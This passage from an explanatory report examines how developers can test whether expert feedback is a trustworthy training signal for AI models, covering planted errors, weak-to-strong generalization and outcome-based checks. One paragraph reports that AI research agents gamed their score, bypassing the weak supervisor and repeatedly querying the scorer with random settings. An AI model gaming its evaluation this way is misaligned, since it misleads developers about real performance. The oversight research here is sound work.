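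Experts may be more like the practised raters than the new ones. If so, they would gain little from a list of sources and could still lose accuracy by reading the AI's verdict. But the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, which suggests that experts might gain more.

### Raters with professional experience

DeepMind's crowdworkers and most of the participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies were not specialists. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested twelve raters with teaching experience, who scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could change their own scores. Dong and colleagues had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points without telling the raters.

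With the AI's help, the raters' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. They also noticed many of the planted errors. In pairs of one altered score and one sound score, they reported less agreement with the AI on the altered one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, so a rater who moved towards the AI could move closer to the reference even if the AI was wrong. The 0.73 also excludes the altered scores, where the AI was most likely to mislead raters. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the gain could come from taking a second look.

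The planted errors were also easier to spot than many real ones. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that raters could confirm by watching the video, and dropped any that required outside knowledge. A doctor checking a treatment plan often needs such outside knowledge. In the study of AI-written research reports, researchers accepted an AI grader's view more readily on topics further from their own work.

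Showing experts every case can cause a different problem when there are too many to review well. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe an AI coach that had held more than 350,000 conversations with people between therapy sessions. At five minutes per conversation, one clinician would need about 15 years of full-time work to review them all. The researchers argue that having clinicians review every output fails at this scale and may even make patients less safe, citing research on how well people stay attentive during long periods of checking. The company that runs the coach instead combines preventive design, live monitoring and regular evaluation by clinicians. The paper is the company's report on its own practice, and it doesn't compare that system with full review.

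### When routing works

Routing cases to people helps only if they are more accurate than the AI on those cases. Suppose a doctor is right on 70% of the cases an AI is unsure about. Sending those cases to the doctor improves the results if the AI is right on 60% of them, and worsens the results if the AI is right on 75%. As the AI improves, a developer may have to send people fewer and fewer cases, until people no longer do better on any group of cases.

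The developer can find that group only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. The confidence of DeepMind's AI tracked its accuracy fairly well, but it measured how often the AI's attempts gave the same answer. If the AI makes the same mistake in all 50 attempts, its confidence is 1 and no person reviews its verdict.

In DeepMind's study, such confident mistakes made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors, and no rater saw the sentences that contained them. Based on the published accuracies, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, while people with quotations were wrong on about 43 of the 280 they received. A model trained on these verdicts could learn to produce more of the errors that raters never saw, and routing would keep sending people other cases because the grader is confident about these.

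## Testing whether feedback can be trusted as a training signal

A developer can't detect an AI grader's confident mistakes from its confidence or its agreement with other graders. To measure how many such mistakes get through, the developer needs cases where the truth can be established without relying on the graders. It can plant errors in the work, train a model on labels it knows to be flawed, set aside hard problems with known answers, or wait for events to show which judgments were right.

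### Planting errors

Suppose a developer takes 100 sound discharge summaries, puts one serious error in each, and mixes them with 100 unaltered ones. The share of planted errors that the raters overlook estimates their miss rate. The developer includes the unaltered summaries because a rater who rejected everything would otherwise appear to have caught every error.

Raters who catch all 100 could still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is the solution of:

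(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately m = 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. So catching all 100 planted errors puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 3%, and lowering the bound to 1% requires catching 300 out of 300. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial experienced it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and warns that seeing no harm doesn't show that a treatment is harmless.

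The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but the bound gets much weaker. If only 10 of the 100 planted errors are missing warnings, a perfect score is still consistent with a miss rate of about 26% on them. The calculation also assumes that the 100 checks are independent. If one careful doctor does them all and catches every error, the developer learns little about how her colleagues would perform.

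Grading 200 summaries would take about 363 hours at 109 minutes per comparison, the time GDPval's newer graders needed. At $90 an hour, that would cost about $33,000, which is far less than the cost of a training run.

Medical Economics reports on a simulation in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some containing errors. All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, but that result depends heavily on how many faulty drafts each physician saw. Someone who catches 80% of errors will still miss at least one out of five about two-thirds of the time, so the miss rate per error is a more useful figure.

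### Planted errors and real ones

People may not plant the kinds of error that models make. When McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, the bugs that contractors inserted were more severe on average than the model's own and harder to spot. The researchers also used bugs that ChatGPT had produced and a rater had reported. These were natural but too easy to spot, because somebody had already caught them. Neither set contains the natural bugs that everyone missed, which are the ones that training doesn't remove.

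One way to find errors that reviewers miss is to recheck work that passed. When a second contractor reviewed answers that a first had rated flawless, the second gave a poor rating to only 6%. Among answers where CriticGPT had flagged a problem and the reviewer could read its critique, 24% received a similarly poor rating. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 24% covers only flagged answers, and a reviewer may accept a persuasive critique that is wrong. Still, a second review by someone from the same pool seems to be a weak check on the first.

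A developer can make planted errors more realistic by basing them on errors that AI models make. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) found that older models' bugs differed from human programmers' and could look correct at first glance. The programmers it surveyed thought most of these bugs were easy to diagnose, except for misread requirements and forgotten special cases. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in medicine, suggests that omissions are particularly hard to notice. Deleting a necessary warning from a good treatment plan may therefore be a better test than inserting a wrong dose.

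Planted errors must not stand out for irrelevant reasons, such as a change in writing style. McAleese and colleagues checked this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which is reassuring, but larger ones did better.

The test also goes out of date. If the developer kept testing the lawyer in the earlier example on mistakes copied from the old memos, she would keep scoring 80%, even though she now catches only 20% of the model's mistakes. A better test would be to run the newly trained model on tasks with known answers, collect its wrong outputs, and see how many of them she accepts.

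### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Raters who miss errors can still produce useful training data if the model learns what they were trying to reward and ignores their slips. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small model in the human's place. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model then learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. When the student ends up better than its supervisor, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure it by the performance gap recovered:

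performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

In one of the experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 41.5%, of the gap. The result would be 0% if the student only matched its supervisor and 100% if it did as well as it does with correct labels. The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor's accuracy is 80% and the student's accuracy with correct labels is 82%, one point of noise in the student's measured accuracy moves the result by 50 percentage points.

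The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training computation varied by a factor of about ten million:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, weakest supervisor and strongest student | about 25% | nearly 80%, by letting the student overrule its supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close | higher, by training models of intermediate size in between |
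| Predicting which chatbot answer a rater prefers | about 10%, almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points more, by first training on the text of the answers |

The worst result is on the task closest to RLHF, since a reward model also predicts raters' preferences. If a weak supervisor predicted 60% of preferences correctly and the ceiling were 75%, recovering 10% of the gap would raise accuracy to only 61.5%. The "correct" labels were also only the choices of OpenAI's human raters, so even a perfect score would have meant matching those raters, including their mistakes.

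The remedy for the language questions changes what the student learns from:

training target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct, but the student judges it incorrect. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the training target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.2, and the student moves further towards "incorrect". This works well if the student already knows the subject and the supervisor doesn't. If the student is confidently wrong, the training reinforces its mistake, and a developer without correct labels couldn't tell which had happened.

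### Errors a model can learn

Labels with the same accuracy can produce models with very different accuracy. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers that judged answers to science questions using features from a language model. They trained one classifier, the student, on labels from another, the supervisor. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every one of the supervisor's mistakes, and it did little better than the supervisor. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was far more accurate than its labels.

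Random labeling mistakes average out in training because nothing about a case predicts them. But if 20 of 100 labels are wrong and all 20 are for elderly patients, a model can lower its training error by learning to misjudge elderly patients. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to a weak supervisor's labels, the student model trained on them roughly matched the supervisor's original accuracy, because it removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

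Another experiment made the supervisor's mistakes trivial to copy by adding its verdict to every question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and even the student that could overrule its supervisor recovered only about 5%, down from around 80%.

Expert mistakes may also be easy to copy. A language model is trained on a lot of medical writing, so it can probably predict what a typical doctor would say, including the mistakes. The students in the main experiments had not learned to imitate small models in this way, and the larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues accept that their results may therefore overstate how well human supervision would work.

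A developer can measure how learnable its own experts' mistakes are by training a model to predict which cases the experts will get wrong, using cases with known answers, and then testing it on new ones. If the model's predictions are no better than chance, the mistakes behave like noise, at least for that model. If they are much better than chance, training on the experts' verdicts is likely to teach the mistakes as well.

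### Later results on weak supervision

Follow-up work has mostly confirmed that the supervisor limits the student. In an image experiment, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student recovered a steadily smaller share of the performance gap as the supervisor got weaker. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, and adds that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues had seen this when the gap between the models was large, with the student's true accuracy often rising and then falling within the first pass through the data.

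The largest improvement comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026). Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chatbot preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

Both models were small, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The team also tried another of the agents' methods, which had recovered 78%, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, which could be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the larger model's knowledge, and they tried only one simple way of prompting it.

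The agents also gamed the measure. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could score well without using the weak supervisor. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried random settings until one scored well. The lesson for developers testing expert feedback is to keep a final set of answers that no human or AI can query during development.

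### From problems experts can judge to harder ones

Another approach avoids flawed labels. Experts label only the problems they can judge reliably, and the model trains on those labels. The developer then tests the model on harder problems, using known answers kept out of training. Researchers call success on the harder problems "easy-to-hard generalization."

The evidence is mixed. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, using maximum Elo ratings between 800 and 1300. The models improved on puzzles rated up to about 1500 and often beyond, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

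Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ran a more systematic test. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = sigmoid(model's ability − question's difficulty)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a model competing against a question instead of one answer against another. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven small models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model ended up worse than before training.

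That seems to contradict two 2024 studies that Kordi and colleagues discuss. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data worked almost as well as training on hard data. Sun and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on easy problems didn't necessarily improve on hard ones, but reward models trained on easy problems could judge answers to hard ones. The reward model result is more relevant to expert feedback, because a reward model only has to recognise good work.

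Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little to do with which questions models got wrong. This may be good news for developers, because if the cases experts can judge include many that are hard for the model, training on them is not really training on easy data.

The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates correct answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), plain fine-tuning on easy planning problems was the only method that didn't help with hard ones, and reinforcement learning helped most. But in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on easier problems didn't improve on harder ones, while training on hard problems also helped with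 easy ones. A developer can't assume either result, so it has to run the test in its own field.

Even a good result may not carry over to problems that no expert can check. The hard test problems have known answers, so somebody managed to solve or verify them, while the uncheckable ones may be both harder and difficult in a different way.

### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes later events show whether the experts were right. A patient recovers or doesn't, a court enforces the clause or strikes it out, other scientists fail to repeat a result, or a program crashes after release. These outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the original work, so they can expose a mistake that every expert shares.

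Corrections from real-world outcomes can be very slow. US regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, and its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it more than five years later, in September 2004. A trial of about 2,600 patients had found that those taking the drug had heart attacks, strokes and related events at nearly twice the rate of those taking a placebo. Patients were harmed in the meantime, and Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

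Doctors can report suspected side effects to regulators at any time, but those reports are a biased sample. Heart attacks are common in older people, so a doctor may well not suspect that a painkiller caused one, whereas a bizarre rash is more likely to prompt a report. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance warns against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Researchers in the Vioxx trial avoided this bias by assigning patients to groups at random and following both groups.

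Every kind of delayed outcome has its own version of this bias. Courts rule only on contracts that somebody disputes and doesn't settle. Scientists choose which studies to repeat, and users report only the bugs they run into. Outcomes also involve luck, so a single patient's recovery is a very noisy reward. If patients recover 80% of the time on a good treatment plan and 70% on a worse one, a study needs roughly 290 patients on each plan to detect the difference reliably.

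A developer can avoid most of the wait by using old cases. The developer gives experts the case file as it stood on the day of the decision, hides what happened next, and compares their verdicts with the outcome. The outcome must be more recent than the model's training data, or the model may have memorized it. Old cases still can't show what would have happened under a treatment that nobody gave.

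### A test that could fail

All of these are indirect measures of what a developer wants to know, which is whether training on expert verdicts makes the model better at the job. McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal test of CriticGPT would have been to train models on feedback from raters with and without its help, then compare the models. They found this too expensive and counted bugs instead. The same test would work for expert feedback in general, in a field where the developer can hide the correct answers from the experts. For example, mathematicians could grade written solutions without the answer key, or programmers could review code without seeing the test results. The model should already do better than the experts on these tasks, since that is when the reliability of their feedback is in doubt.

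The developer would train copies of the same model on the same prompts, for the same number of steps, with different rewards:

| Reward | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Experts' verdicts | How well expert feedback works |
| Hidden correct answers | The best that training could achieve |
| An AI grader's verdicts | Whether the experts add anything |
| Experts' verdicts, shuffled among answers to the same prompt | How much the model gains from training on a meaningless reward |

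Suppose the four models then solve 72%, 80%, 74% and 60% of new problems. Expert feedback has produced 60% of the possible improvement, (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), so it is a sound training signal in this field. But the AI grader did slightly better, so the money spent on experts was wasted.

A model can get more answers right while its remaining mistakes become more harmful, so measuring accuracy isn't enough. A new group of experts should also grade the finished models' answers, and the developer should count how many wrong answers the experts accept per 100 answers graded. The share of wrong answers accepted would be misleading, because for the lawyer it rose from 20% to 80% even though she missed 20 mistakes both before and after training.

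The developer should write down in advance what would count as failure. Expert feedback fails if the model trained on it is no more accurate than the one trained on shuffled verdicts, or if experts accept more wrong answers per 100 than they did before training. It also fails if the experts' approval keeps rising after true accuracy has started to fall. To detect this last failure, training has to continue well past the point where a cautious developer would stop, since the damage in the rubric experiments appeared late.

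With 1,000 prompts, 8 answers to each and an hour of expert time per answer, one training run on expert verdicts would cost $720,000 in pay. A single run isn't enough, because two runs with identical settings in the Rubric Dropout experiments differed by 3 points. Three runs would cost about $2.2 million, not counting grading by fresh experts or computing.

Passing the test in mathematics would not show that feedback can be trusted in law or medicine, where experts agree less and a model may learn their mistakes more easily. The developer could repeat the test in those fields using old cases with the outcomes hidden. This version would have fewer cases and noisier answers, so it could detect only a large failure.
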